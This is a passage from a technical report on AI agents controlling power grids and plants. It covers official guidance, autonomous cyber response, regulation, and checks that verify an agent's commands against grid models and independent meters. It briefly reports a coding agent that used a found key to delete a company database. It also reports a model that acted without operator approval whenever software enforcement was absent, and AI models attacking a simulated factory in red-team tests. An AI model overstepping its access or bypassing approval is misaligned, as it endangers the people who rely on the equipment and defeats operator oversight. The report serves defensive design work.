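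The agencies' guidance is the most detailed official advice on AI in control systems so far. Its table of AI uses by Purdue level mostly covers predictive models. At level 1, small pre-trained models in some modern controllers detect anomalies or help maintain a known safe state. At levels 2 and 3, models check for early signs of equipment trouble, and some give operators recommendations. The table places language models and agents in the business network. It lists typical and potential uses without identifying which are safe, so an owner cannot justify an agent's authority by its Purdue level alone.

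The agencies write that systems such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may be unreliable and can invent information. By safety they mean protection from physical harm, not cyber security, but they don't define a safety decision. Raising a reactor's pressure limit is clearly one, and opening a power line might be too, since an outage can endanger people who depend on powered medical equipment. The ceilings above are stricter for protective equipment and leave other dangerous commands to an operator.

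The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They warn that when AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI does change control logic, they suggest bringing in a person at set points, triggered by a threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the equipment's state. Because the agencies recommend limiting such control rather than forbidding it, their advice leaves room for an agent to act alone on minor matters.

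The agencies prefer a network design in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, ideally through a one-way transfer, so that the AI has no lasting connection into the plant. An owner who wants an agent to act after approval must therefore depart from this design. For new connections, the agencies advise using the existing, approved remote-access route and testing the connections for safety effects. They also recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of staff and other machines.

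The agencies expect every AI-enabled process to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should choose in advance the level of performance at which they will switch the AI off. The owner of a feeder agent, for example, might return to the operators' ordinary procedure if two of the agent's last fifty proposals would have broken a voltage limit. Operators can only take over if they have kept their skills, so the agencies recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including temperature sensors and their own senses. They also suggest contracts that let the operator disable a product's AI features.

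The guidance is voluntary by its own terms, so an owner can ignore it without breaking the law. The NSA, the US intelligence agency that co-wrote it, gives the simplest version of the test in its announcement, which says that owners should integrate AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

### Autonomous response to cyberattacks

The strongest pressure to let agents act alone comes from cyber security, where attackers may move faster than people can approve a response. Booz Allen Hamilton, a US defence and security contractor, published a laboratory test in October 2026 in which AI models attacked a replica of a factory's control systems. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026).

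According to an earlier Booz Allen report, attackers in 2025 took under 30 minutes on average to spread beyond the first system they entered. Because attackers move this quickly, the company wants defenders to approve certain actions in advance, such as isolating compromised systems and revoking suspicious access, and let software carry them out automatically within defined thresholds, as ExecutiveBiz describes in *Booz Allen Report Warns of AI-Enabled Cyberthreats*. Managers would first agree on who has authority over these actions and how much operational risk is acceptable.

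The 16-minute result comes from one test in one laboratory. Booz Allen chose the objectives and did not name the models, people approved every exploit and every action with a possible physical effect, and nobody has independently repeated the test, as Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest, because in March it announced a product for autonomous remediation that was due to launch soon. The product is part of a suite described in Help Net Security's *Booz Allen's Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* (2026).

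Attacks took much longer in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Two OpenAI models took over a hardened, simulated office network in every run they completed, but the faster model's median run lasted 15.4 hours and the slower one's 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). No staff or AI responded to the intrusion, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended.

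The two tests had different goals and starting points, and the second included no control systems, so their times are not directly comparable. Still, the tests suggest that the time available depends heavily on the network. An owner may be able to gain hours by strengthening the boundary between the office and plant networks, without giving an agent new authority.

Real intrusions are also getting faster. Attackers used commercial language models in a campaign against Mexican government bodies that reached the office network of a water utility serving the Monterrey region, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*. The models sped up known techniques. The attempt to get into the utility's control systems failed, and Dragos, the security company that investigated, found no evidence of a compromise there.

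Against speed, an owner has to set the cost of a false alarm, since isolating a healthy device can stop a process. A simple comparison shows when acting at once is worth it. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, L the loss that immediate isolation prevents compared with waiting for a person, and C the cost of isolating a healthy device. Acting at once is better on average if

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L)

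Suppose that wrongly isolating an office computer costs $500 and that immediately isolating an infected one saves $50,000. Isolating at once is then worthwhile if at least 1% of alerts are real. If wrongly isolating a controller ruins a $200,000 batch and isolating an infected one saves $1 million, the threshold rises to about 17%.

Few alerts may be that reliable, because real attacks are rare. Suppose that two of 10,000 unusual events in a year are intrusions. A detector that catches 95% of intrusions and flags 1% of harmless events will produce about 102 alerts, of which about two are real. With only 2% of alerts real, the office computer passes the test and the controller fails it. The controller would pass only if the detector flagged fewer than one in a thousand harmless events. The agencies similarly advise owners to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones. The formula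 also works only if money can measure every loss, so an owner should not use it where isolation could injure someone.

The speed argument is even weaker when the responder is a language model. The incident-response agent that Gao and colleagues tested took an average of 20 minutes to plan five actions, longer than the fastest run in Booz Allen's test. A faster model would help, but Booz Allen itself proposes approved actions with defined thresholds, which amount to a scripted playbook. Such a playbook can isolate a listed office computer within seconds without a language model.

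Cutting the link between the business network and the plant is a good candidate for automatic action. The owner can disconnect it during a planned exercise and check whether the controllers, operator screens and alarms keep working. If they do, a playbook may cut the link on a strong alert, which gives people time to decide what to do inside the plant. Meanwhile, an agent can gather logs and explain the alert. At plants that need data from the business network to run safely, engineers would have to remove that dependence first.

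AI can also save time before an attack. In a simulated test, researchers at PNNL (2026), a US national laboratory, used an AI tool to strengthen a water-treatment plant's defences against an attack of more than 100 steps. The work took three hours, whereas most systems would have needed weeks to reconstruct such an attack. An AI tool can do this kind of work without any authority over the live plant.

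In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Robert Lee (2026) argues that many infrastructure owners are not ready for autonomous decisions of any kind. Lee has experience in the field as chief executive of Dragos, but his company also sells the kind of monitoring he recommends. His main point is that many plants record too little about their control networks to establish afterwards whether an attack, a malfunction or an operator's error caused an incident. An agent adds another possible cause. If a pump stops and nobody has kept a record of the commands sent to it, staff cannot tell whether to look for an intruder, repair the pump or withdraw the agent.

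Dragos reports that industrial organisations with thorough monitoring detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. These organisations probably have better security in other respects too, so monitoring may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a delay of weeks suggests that many plants lose much more time to slow detection and investigation than to waiting for approval, and an agent could not have contained an intrusion that its data did not show.

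Lee also asks what would happen if a supplier withdrew its AI product overnight. He advises documenting where operations depend on AI and keeping the ability to run without it. He reports that some operators of battery, solar and wind farms are already exploring agents, but he names none.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for this category include managing risks throughout the system's life, keeping automatic logs, providing for human oversight, and achieving suitable accuracy and robustness. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has deferred them to 2 December 2027.

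Whether a response agent counts as a safety component depends on what it does. The Act's definition, as adopted in 2024, covers a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An agent that disconnects power lines could meet that definition, while one that answers planners' questions about outage procedures probably would not. The Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cyber security, so a containment agent might fall outside the category even though its commands can stop an industrial process. Because the preamble guides interpretation but is not binding, the owner of such an agent should get legal advice.

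The United States has no comparable law for AI in infrastructure, but it has binding rules for the high-voltage grid. Federal law makes NERC's reliability standards mandatory and enforceable, as a FERC staff witness told the Senate. These standards do not cover factories, water works or most local distribution feeders.

Three of the standards are directly relevant to an agent in a control room. PER-003 requires certified system operators in real-time positions that affect reliability. Under TOP-001, a transmission operator must act to keep its area reliable and ensure that real-time conditions are assessed at least every 30 minutes. COM-002 requires the receiver of a spoken operating instruction to repeat it back, as the technician did in Arizona in 2011. These duties fall on organisations and their staff, so an owner whose agent opens the wrong line would still be responsible for the result.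 An agent that sends commands electronically would bypass the repeat-back, so the owner would need another way to catch misunderstandings.

NERC's cyber-security standards, known as CIP, are changing too. In March, FERC approved 11 modified standards in *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). On the same day, FERC (2026) announced a revised definition of a control centre and new baseline controls for systems whose compromise would have a low impact on the grid. Before connecting an agent, an owner should check whether these standards cover the computers that run it, because moving the agent to a different network may change whether they apply.

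Neither FERC nor NERC appears to have issued a rule for agents that send commands. FERC's order of 16 July 2026 directs NERC to write standards for computational loads, a category that includes data centres, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC directs NERC to submit rules addressing risks* (2026). That order treats computing as a consumer of power, but NERC is also reviewing the CIP standards against emerging risks, including AI, according to Buchanan's *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (2026). NERC released the resulting roadmap in January. One of its main findings, as Georgoulis reports in *CIP Roadmap*, is that the grid depends increasingly on low-impact systems. Many small systems running the same agent could make the same mistake at once, so a low rating for each one may understate the risk.

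Until specific rules exist, owners can draw on voluntary frameworks. EPRI has started SAFERai.power, which will produce a list of failure modes, degrees of autonomy and tiers of use, as well as evidence templates and an open-source assessment tool. It has more than 25 founding members, including NERC, PJM and Duke Energy, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. Suppliers and utilities would both document their risks, which would help buyers who now have to rely on the vendor's claims alone.

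AAIGF-E, a framework published in the journal *Smart Cities*, contains 111 controls. A small utility could spend months on them and still leave its agent with a login that can open every breaker. The utility would do better to decide first which commands the agent may issue, then work through the controls that apply to those commands and assign someone to test each control.

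## Checking each command against a model of the grid or plant

The strongest command checks run outside the agent and calculate what a proposed command would do before any equipment moves. They don't depend on the agent's reasons for proposing the command, so they can stop an unsafe one whether it came from an invented number or an out-of-date maintenance note.

### From proposal to release

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, describes a prototype check for transmission grids. The agent has no login to the equipment, and each proposal goes through these steps:

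1. The software accepts only commands from a closed list. TwinGridShield's list has four: change a generator's output, open a branch, disconnect a share of the load at a bus, and do nothing. Free text and unknown commands stop here.
2. It checks that every field is present, that the named line or generator exists, and that each number lies within a set range.
3. It applies the command to a copy of the present state estimate, and a power-flow solver calculates the result.
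4. It compares the predicted flows, generator outputs and disconnected load with their limits.
5. If every limit holds, it releases the command. Otherwise it fails closed: the equipment receives nothing, the software lists the limits that the command would break, and a human operator takes over.

Both the operator and the agent can use the reasons given in the last step. If the reason is "Line 2 would carry 100 MW and its rating is 80 MW", the operator knows what to verify and the agent can propose something else. Rojas and colleagues recommend a fixed number of retries, after which the system reports failure. Failing closed leaves the equipment as it was, which may be dangerous if a line is already overloaded, so the system must call the operator immediately.

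Process plants can use the same steps. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a language-model agent that can change settings in a commercial air-handling plant of the kind that keeps industrial rooms dry. The agent has a single route for commands, and software on that route checks that the setting is on the allowed list, that the value is in range, and that no person has recently changed the plant's settings. The software also limits the size of each step and the total change per hour, enforces a wait between changes, and reads each value back after writing it. These checks are sensible and easy to run, but none of them predicts what the change will do to the air.

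A plant needs a process simulation instead of the power-flow solver to make that prediction. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) copies a simulated distillation column, runs the agent's proposed settings on the copy, and accepts them only if nine constraints hold. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) also rejects changes that stay within limits but worsen control. No such simulation covers containment commands, so the check should block any command to isolate a device whose connections are not on record.

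### Why a correctly formed command can still be unsafe

The first two steps check only the command, not the load on the lines, so they cannot distinguish a safe "Open line 1" from a dangerous one. In Rafy's main test, every unsafe proposal was deliberately well formed, so a check of types and ranges let all of them through. A filter for suspicious wording in the agent's input let half of them through.

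A command can also be wrong without breaking any physical limit. Blakely (2026), in *Checking DER Commands Against Grid Context Catches Credentialed Attacks Static Checks Miss*, simulated commands to solar panels and other small generators. Operators in the simulations routinely reduce solar output when the electricity price is negative. The same reduction at noon on a day with a positive price and normal voltages wastes useful power, but a power-flow check may not reject it.

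Blakely's remedy compares each command with the 25 most similar situations in the feeder's history, judged by voltage, hour, price, system load and sunlight. The software blocks a command if its value is too far from what operators chose in those situations. In an offline test on two simulated feeders, this check blocked 47.3% and 50.5% of the badly timed reductions, compared with 18.5% and 16.0% when it ignored the surrounding conditions. It also blocked 1.28% of legitimate commands. In live tests, which mostly used shallow reductions, it blocked only 3.9% of those commands.

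Blakely was writing about attackers, but this check would work the same way on an agent's mistaken commands. The operators in the study followed simulated rules based on one region and one year, and real operators are less consistent. A comparison with history would also tend to reject an unusual command in an unusual emergency, when it may be the right one. The check is better suited to sending a command to a person than to blocking it.

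### TwinGridShield's rule and its guarantee

Rafy states the release rule as a function G of the present state x and the proposed command a:

G(x, a) = 1 if a is well formed and f̂(x, a) ∈ S, and 0 otherwise

Here f̂(x, a) is the state the network model predicts after the command, and S is the set of states the owner considers safe. A state belongs to S if the network remains connected, the calculation has a solution, every branch is within its rating, every generator is within its output range, total disconnected load is within its limit, and disconnected load among critical customers is within a smaller limit. The software releases a command only if G = 1.

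Rafy then proves that no released command takes the grid outside S, given three assumptions. Writing x′ for the real state after the command, they are:

1. Every request to the equipment passes through the check, so no command a reaches it without a value of G(x, a).
2. The equipment carries out only released commands, so if it carries out a, then G(x, a) = 1.
3. The prediction is exact for every quantity that S limits, so f̂(x, a) = x′.

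If the equipment carried out command a, then G(x, a) = 1, so f̂(x, a) is in S, and by the third assumption x′ is in S too.

An owner can largely secure the first two assumptions through access control. They failed at PocketOS, where a coding agent found a key that let it act directly and deleted the company's database. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) gives evidence that software can enforce such boundaries whichever model proposes the command. The assistant it describes works on a simulated copy of the Greek transmission network. Software outside the language model allows only listed tools, caps the number of steps, and blocks any action with side effects until an operator approves it. These rules held in all 1,416 test runs with four language models. Without the software, one of those models acted without approval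 in all 45 runs that required it. Enforcement took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

The third assumption never holds exactly, because measurements have errors and equipment records go out of date. The guarantee also covers only the limits included in S, so if S has no voltage limit, a released command can still push the voltage too high.

The rule can also block helpful commands when the grid is already outside its limits, as it often is when a response agent starts work. Suppose a storm trips the first of the three lines while the town needs 200 MW. The other two then carry 100 MW each, above their 80 MW ratings. Raising the town's own generation by 20 MW would cut this to 90 MW each, but the rule would block the command because the predicted state is still outside S. An increase in generation would pass only if a single command added at least 40 MW. An owner could add an exception for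 commands that reduce every existing violation and create no new one, with a deadline for getting back inside S. Rafy's tests of model errors, described next, left out networks that were already outside their limits, so their results don't cover how such an exception would perform.

### When the model of the grid is wrong

Rafy tested the check on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test network with five generators and 20 branches. A power-flow program labelled each possible command as safe or unsafe. In 500 of the 1,000 trials, which represented an agent under attack, a random number generator chose an unsafe command with a probability of 84%, producing 421 unsafe commands (84.2%). Rafy set that probability and no language model took part, so the 84.2% result does not measure how often any model proposes dangerous commands.

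TwinGridShield released none of the 421 commands. Any working version of the software would have done the same, because the check used the same network model, loads and ratings that were used to label the commands. The result confirms that the code follows its rule, but it does not measure safety on a real grid, partly because the branch ratings were artificial. The check took a median of 0.18 milliseconds, though on a very small network.

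In the more informative test, Rafy varied the true loads or ratings while the check kept using the recorded values, then measured the share of truly unsafe commands that the check released.

| Size of the error | Loads wrong by up to this much, in either direction | True ratings this much lower than recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

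Load errors had less effect than rating errors because they were random at each bus, so an overestimate at one bus could offset an underestimate at another. The rating errors all went in the dangerous direction. Real load errors can also all go in that direction, for instance when a heatwave raises demand above the forecast at every bus, so 5.63% may be optimistic. A real network is unlikely to have every rating 20% too high, but one wrong rating on an important line is enough to cause a problem.

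The three-line network shows how a small error in the model's data can let an unsafe command through, even when the agent and the solver make no arithmetic mistake. The state estimate puts the town's load at 150 MW, and the agent proposes to open the first line. The solver predicts 75 MW on each remaining line, below the rating of 80 MW, so the check releases the command. If the true load is 165 MW, 10% higher than the estimate, each line carries 82.5 MW and is overloaded by about 3%. If the load is correct but the true ratings are 20% below the recorded ones, the same 75 MW flows on lines that can carry only 64 MW, an overload of 17%.

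### What a safety margin costs

An owner can allow for such errors by setting the check's threshold below the actual limit. To cover a true load up to 10% above the measured one, the check should release the command only if the predicted flow is at most 80 / 1.1, or about 72.7 MW. Each allowance also blocks some commands that would have been safe. The figures in the last column below apply if the data are correct and the town's load is spread evenly between 100 and 160 MW at the times when someone wants to open the line.

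| Allowance | Highest predicted flow per line | Highest measured load | Safe openings refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 MW | 160 MW | 0% |
| Load 10% above measured | 72.7 MW | 145.5 MW | 24% |
| Ratings 20% below recorded | 64 MW | 128 MW | 53% |
| Both | 58.2 MW | 116.4 MW | 73% |

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured how adding a margin changes the share of safe requests that a check refuses, using a simulated distribution feeder with 123 buses and 26 solar installations. The requests were to let groups of solar units produce more power, which raises the voltage. The voltage limit was 1.05 pu. With correct records and no margin, a power-flow check refused 3% of the safe requests. It refused 51% with a margin of 0.5% and all of them with a margin of 1%.

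When the records listed a solar unit on the wrong one of the feeder's three phases, the check approved 42% of the unsafe requests without a margin, 13% with the 0.5% margin, and none with the 1% margin. Every safe request in the study lay within 1% of the limit, so the study's refusal rates are much higher than an owner would see over a normal week. However, requests near the limit are common on a feeder with a lot of solar power, and those are the requests that need checking.

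In Rafy's study, TwinGridShield refused no safe commands even with load errors of 20%, which suggests that few of the safe commands in the test came close to a limit.

A fixed margin is larger than necessary when the data are good and may be too small when they are poor. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of checks for robots and vehicles, describes a margin that grows with the uncertainty in the current data. A vehicle may move only if its measured clearance, minus the uncertainty in that measurement, exceeds its stopping distance. A grid check could widen its margin as readings get older and refuse the command if a reading it needs is missing. Correcting the equipment records is usually better than either kind of margin, since it removes the error without refusing useful commands. An owner can also confirm the prediction with measurements from an independent source.

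### Solvers, second language models and forecasts

Some designs ask a second language model to review the first one's command. *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (2024) uses an Actor that proposes an action, a Validator that judges it, and a Reprompter that sends it back for improvement. Vyas and Mercangöz used a similar arrangement for their laboratory heaters, but their system applied the best available proposal after the last retry instead of blocking the command.

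Using a second model to check the first one's commands helps less than the second model's error rate suggests. Suppose the first model proposes an unsafe command in 2% of cases and the second misses one unsafe command in ten. If their errors were independent, an unsafe command would pass the check in 0.2% of cases. But if both models read the same misleading note, both may fail because of it, which is a common-cause failure. The second model may then accept nearly all of the first one's unsafe commands, leaving the rate close to 2%.

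Zhang and colleagues built Grid-Agent's validator around a power-flow solver, so it is more than a second opinion of this kind, although Rafy's comparison lists it as a language-model sandbox. It differs from TwinGridShield mainly in the standard a plan has to meet, because Grid-Agent can keep a plan that removes only some of the violations and continue from there. That is reasonable on a simulated copy of the grid, where nobody loses power between attempts. On live equipment, fixed code should decide which intermediate states are acceptable.

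A language model can still check things that no solver covers, such as whether the command matches what the operator asked for or whether a note mentions a crew working on the line. The owner should let it block a command or call a person, but never let it approve a command the solver has rejected.

A forecasting model can also replace a solver. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) tested one on recorded data from a water-treatment testbed, with artificial disturbances added. TimesFM, a Google model that continues a series of numbers, forecasts the water level in a tank 24 steps ahead. If the forecast exceeds the critical level of 1,000 mm, a small Gemini language model proposes three ways to drain the tank, each with a rate and a duration. Software discards impossible values and picks the proposal with the lowest predicted peak.

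Gopali and colleagues call this "physics-grounded", but the forecasting model never predicts what draining does. The software adds a straight-line term to the forecast:

adjusted level at step t = forecast level at step t + μ × min(t + 1, δ)

where μ is the drain rate in millimetres per step, as a negative number, and δ is the number of steps. A drain of 40 mm per step for ten steps therefore always lowers the predicted level by 400 mm. It would do so even if the valve were stuck or more water were flowing in. Gopali and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out such effects and suggest replacing it with a calibrated simulator.

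The selection rule is also weaker than TwinGridShield's because it takes the best proposal even if it doesn't keep the tank below the limit. The system intervened in 8 of the 15 trials. In 3 of those, the predicted peak stayed above 1,000 mm, reaching 1,141 mm in one. A check that failed closed would have called an operator in all three. The other five predicted peaks were between 903 and 998 mm, still above the plant's high-level alarm at 800 mm.

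Gopali and colleagues report that their system prevented five breaches in 15 trials, compared with four and two when older forecasting models replaced TimesFM. But each forecasting model predicted its own peaks, so the versions were not tested on the same task. The version that prevented four breaches intervened only four times and succeeded every time. A prevented breach means only that the adjusted forecast fell below 1,000 mm, because no tank was actually drained.

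The paper also credits the forecast with blocking proposals to add water to a tank that was about to overflow. Under the published procedure, the range check rejects those proposals before they reach the forecast step. This is a good argument for range checks, but it does not show whether the forecasting model stopped any dangerous action.

A forecast can still warn that a tank is filling, and it may be the only option where nobody has built a simulation. But for deciding whether to release a command, an owner should prefer a solver or simulator that calculates the command's effect from the equipment's properties.

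### What a steady-state check leaves out

TwinGridShield's solver calculates the condition in which the grid would settle after a command, but not how the grid gets there. Opening a line can make generators swing against each other for several seconds, and protection may trip during the swing. *Impact Assessment of Hypothesized Cyberattacks on Interconnected Bulk Power Systems* (2018) describes cases in which a power flow has a solution but a simulation over time shows growing oscillations. The power flow can also fail to find a solution when the simulation reaches a stable condition. A steady-state check can therefore let through a command that destabilizes the grid or block a workable one. For commands that open major lines or change a large generator's output, the owner should add a simulation over time.

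TwinGridShield also leaves out voltage because it uses DC power flow, the simplified method from the three-line example, which assumes every voltage is normal. A full AC power flow calculates voltages and reactive power, and Xia's results suggest that it works well when the records are right. Even for requests close to the limit, the AC check approved only 3% of the unsafe ones, and none of those exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%.

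TwinGridShield also checks one command at a time, which fails if an agent sends commands faster than the measurements update. Suppose the agent proposes to open line 1 and then line 2 while the town needs 150 MW. For the first command, the solver predicts 75 MW on each remaining line. If the second check still uses measurements from when line 1 was closed, the solver predicts 100 MW on line 1 and 50 MW on line 3, both within their ratings. TwinGridShield releases both commands, and line 3 then carries all 150 MW on a rating of 80 MW. The software should hold the second command until new measurements show the effect of the first. It should also check the whole plan in advance, because a safe first step may leave no safe second step.

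Finally, the check doesn't cover what happens if something else fails. If line 1 opens while the town is drawing 150 MW over the lines, the two remaining lines stay within their ratings, but if either trips, the other has to carry all 150 MW, or 188% of its rating. A check can cover this by adding an N-1 calculation for each remaining element. On a network with 20 branches, this would take less than 4 milliseconds at TwinGridShield's speed. The stricter test would block opening line 1 whenever the town draws more than 80 MW over the lines, so planned work would usually need extra generation in the town first.

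Even an N-1 calculation predicts only the first overload. To predict a cascade like the one in 2011, the model would also need the settings of the relays and automatic schemes that act next. The owner should put their trip thresholds into S alongside the equipment ratings. Otherwise, a flow that every line can carry could pass the check but trigger a scheme like the one that cut off San Diego at 8,000 amps.

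## When the check relies on the same wrong data as the agent

An agent and its command check usually work from the same records. If a record is wrong, both reach the same wrong answer, and an operator who sees them agree may trust the command more than they should.

A distribution feeder usually carries power on three conductors, called phases A, B and C, and a small solar unit often connects to only one of them. When the unit produces more power, the voltage rises mainly on that phase. Suppose the operator has been limiting the output of two neighbouring solar units, and an agent proposes to let them produce more. The records list unit 1 on phase A and unit 2 on phase B, but both are on phase B. The extra output from each unit would raise the voltage of its phase by 0.008 pu, and the upper limit is 1.05 pu.

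| | Phase A | Phase B |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage now | 1.037 pu | 1.037 pu |
| Prediction from the records | 1.045 pu | 1.045 pu |
| Real result | 1.037 pu | 1.053 pu |

The agent's solver predicts 1.045 pu, so the agent proposes the change. The check runs its own power flow on the same network model, also gets 1.045 pu, and approves. A more accurate solver would give the same number, because the mistake is in the network model's data.

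Agreement is evidence of safety only if the check would probably have disagreed about an unsafe command. In the November 2026 simulation study by Xia described earlier, the ordinary power-flow check approved 3% of unsafe requests when the records were right, but 42% when they listed a solar unit on the wrong phase. Given equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests, about 3% of its approvals would be unsafe in the first case. In the second, the share would be at least 30%, even if the check also approved every safe request:

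42 / (42 + 100) ≈ 0.30

### How often the records are wrong

Phase records go out of date for ordinary reasons. According to NASPI (2017), a North American group that works on grid measurement, crews repairing a feeder after a storm may reconnect a street to a different phase, sometimes by accident, and utilities have traditionally relied on the crews' handwritten notes to track such changes. *Distribution System Model Calibration Tasks* (Blakely, 2024) also lists routine maintenance and old record systems as reasons utilities often lack accurate models. *Unbalanced Multi-Phase Distribution Grid Topology Estimation and Bus Phase Identification* (2018) reports that up to 10% of phase labels are wrong or unknown in some distribution grids.

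Blakely and Reno, in *Spectral Clustering for Customer Phase Identification Using AMI Voltage Timeseries*, examined three real feeders in the north-eastern United States, each with roughly 1,000 customers. Voltages on the same phase tend to rise and fall together, so software can group customers by comparing 15 months of smart-meter readings. The groups did not match the utility's phase labels for about 9% of customers on the first feeder and, based on the published counts, about 18% on the other two. The utility had spent extra time improving the first feeder's records, which may explain part of the difference.

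These are estimates because no one had inspected every connection, but street photographs confirmed some of the errors. On one street, the utility's records listed all four transformers on phase A, but the photographs showed that only one was. The method also depends partly on the records it is meant to correct. It names each group after the phase that the records list for most customers in the group, so it would fail if most of those labels were wrong.

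Field inspection avoids that problem. *Applying Sensor-Based Phase Identification With AMI Voltage in Distribution Systems*, by Blakely, Reno and colleagues, reports that a utility's field checks on four feeders confirmed the software's predictions, and that the corrected model produced voltages closer to the measured ones. An owner should make these corrections before letting an agent change solar output.

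High-voltage grids have similar problems. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported to its regulator that a wrong control setting in its network model had weakened its ability to foresee violations after an equipment failure, according to White & Case's *NERC Case Notes*. An agent and a check that both used this model would have missed the same violations, much as overstated line ratings led TwinGridShield to release up to 30% of unsafe commands in Rafy's tests. Some model errors are easier to notice than a wrong phase label, which usually produces a normal-looking answer. In the case behind NERC's *External Model Data Causing State Estimator to Not Converge* (2018), the state estimator stopped producing a solution, so staff could at least tell that something was wrong.

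### Why more checkers of the same kind add little

Comparing a model with others trained on the same data can miss most of these errors. Bahi and Masrur tried this on their simulated feeder, comparing the load forecaster with five such models. The comparison scored 0.99 out of 1 at detecting values that had changed after the forecaster produced them. But it flagged only 19% of the forecaster's own load errors, because the other five models had learned to make the same ones.

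A second method ran a power flow on the forecaster's figures. It scored 0.87 on errors in the voltage estimates, which it could check against its own calculation, but 0.05 on errors in the forecasts, which it used as inputs.

Language models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers and measured how strongly their mistakes were correlated. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much independent evidence as this many separate ones:

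n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Hossain and colleagues ran five small models with two styles of prompt each and counted each combination as a separate model. The errors of these ten had an average correlation of 0.206, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent models. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

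Buying the second model from another company may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, but so do accurate models in general. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. Mixing large and small models gave more independent evidence, but the majority vote of the three leading models was still more accurate. None of these tests involved grid commands. Even two models with completely independent errors would approve the solar request, because both would read that unit 1 is on phase A.

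### Recomputing the claim from an independent reading

Xia tested a check that looks for evidence outside the shared data. Xia simulated two versions of a feeder, a hidden "true" one and the operator's copy, and put errors into the copy. The study covered 1,654 requests from groups of two to five solar units to increase their output. Software sized each request so that the highest true voltage would end up just above or just below the limit.

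The independent evidence came from smart meters, which utilities install mainly for billing and read over a separate network. For each request, the check picks the four metered points where the solver predicts the largest rise in voltage, and reads those meters. It then requires, at every point j,

yⱼ + Δv̂ⱼ ≤ V_max + τ

where yⱼ is the meter reading, Δv̂ⱼ is the predicted rise, V_max is the 1.05 pu limit and τ is a tolerance, which Xia set to zero. The claim to be tested is "the voltage will stay below the limit", and the rule recomputes that claim without using the state estimate of the present voltage.

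Comparing the reading with the estimate would be less effective than recomputing the claim from the reading. Suppose the estimate is 1.037 pu, the meter reads 1.043 pu and the predicted rise is 0.008 pu. Meters in the study were typically off by about 0.003 pu, so a gap of 0.006 pu between the reading and the estimate might not be large enough to trigger an alarm. But adding the predicted rise to the meter reading gives 1.051 pu, so the recomputed claim fails and the check refuses the request.

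If a request passes the rule, the true voltage at a metered point can exceed 1.05 pu by at most the amount the meter reads low plus the amount the solver underestimates the voltage rise. If the meter reads 0.003 pu low and the solver underestimates the rise by 0.001 pu, the voltage could reach 1.054 pu. For the two solar units, the solver underestimates the rise on phase B by 0.008 pu. Accurate meters at both units would read 1.037 pu, the rule would compute 1.045 pu, and the request would pass.

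### Testing the prediction with a trial step

The operator can find an error in the predicted rise only by changing something and measuring the result. Xia's check first applies half of the requested increase. The solver uses the records to predict a rise of 0.004 pu on phase B, but the meters show 0.008 pu because both units are actually on that phase. The voltage is then 1.045 pu, still within the limit, and the check can reject the rest of the request and alert an operator. A meter that always reads 0.003 pu high doesn't affect the measured rise, because the error cancels when the check subtracts the first reading from the second.

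*Inverter Probing for Power Distribution Network Topology Processing* (2018) applies the same principle on a larger scale, changing the output of many solar inverters to work out how a network is connected.

A trial step has to be small enough to be safe even if the model is wrong, but large enough to measure. Xia's check tries half the requested change only if the voltage would stay within the limit when the real rise is 1.5 times the predicted one, with an allowance for meter error. Otherwise it tries a quarter. With random noise of 0.001 pu in each reading, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about 0.0014 pu. In the example, a half step reveals a discrepancy of 0.004 pu, or 2.8 standard deviations, while a quarter step reveals only 0.002 pu, or 1.4 standard deviations, which could easily be noise.

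The table gives Xia's results for wrong phase labels, and the cost of each check when the records are right.

| Check | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase label | Safe requests refused, correct records |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary power-flow check | 42% | 3% |
| Also compare four smart meters with the estimate | 40% | 4% |
| Also recompute the claim from the solar units' own telemetry | 29% | 18% |
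| Also recompute the claim from smart meters | 28% | 21% |
| Also make a trial step | 21% | 3% |
| Recompute from smart meters, then make a trial step | 12% | 22% |

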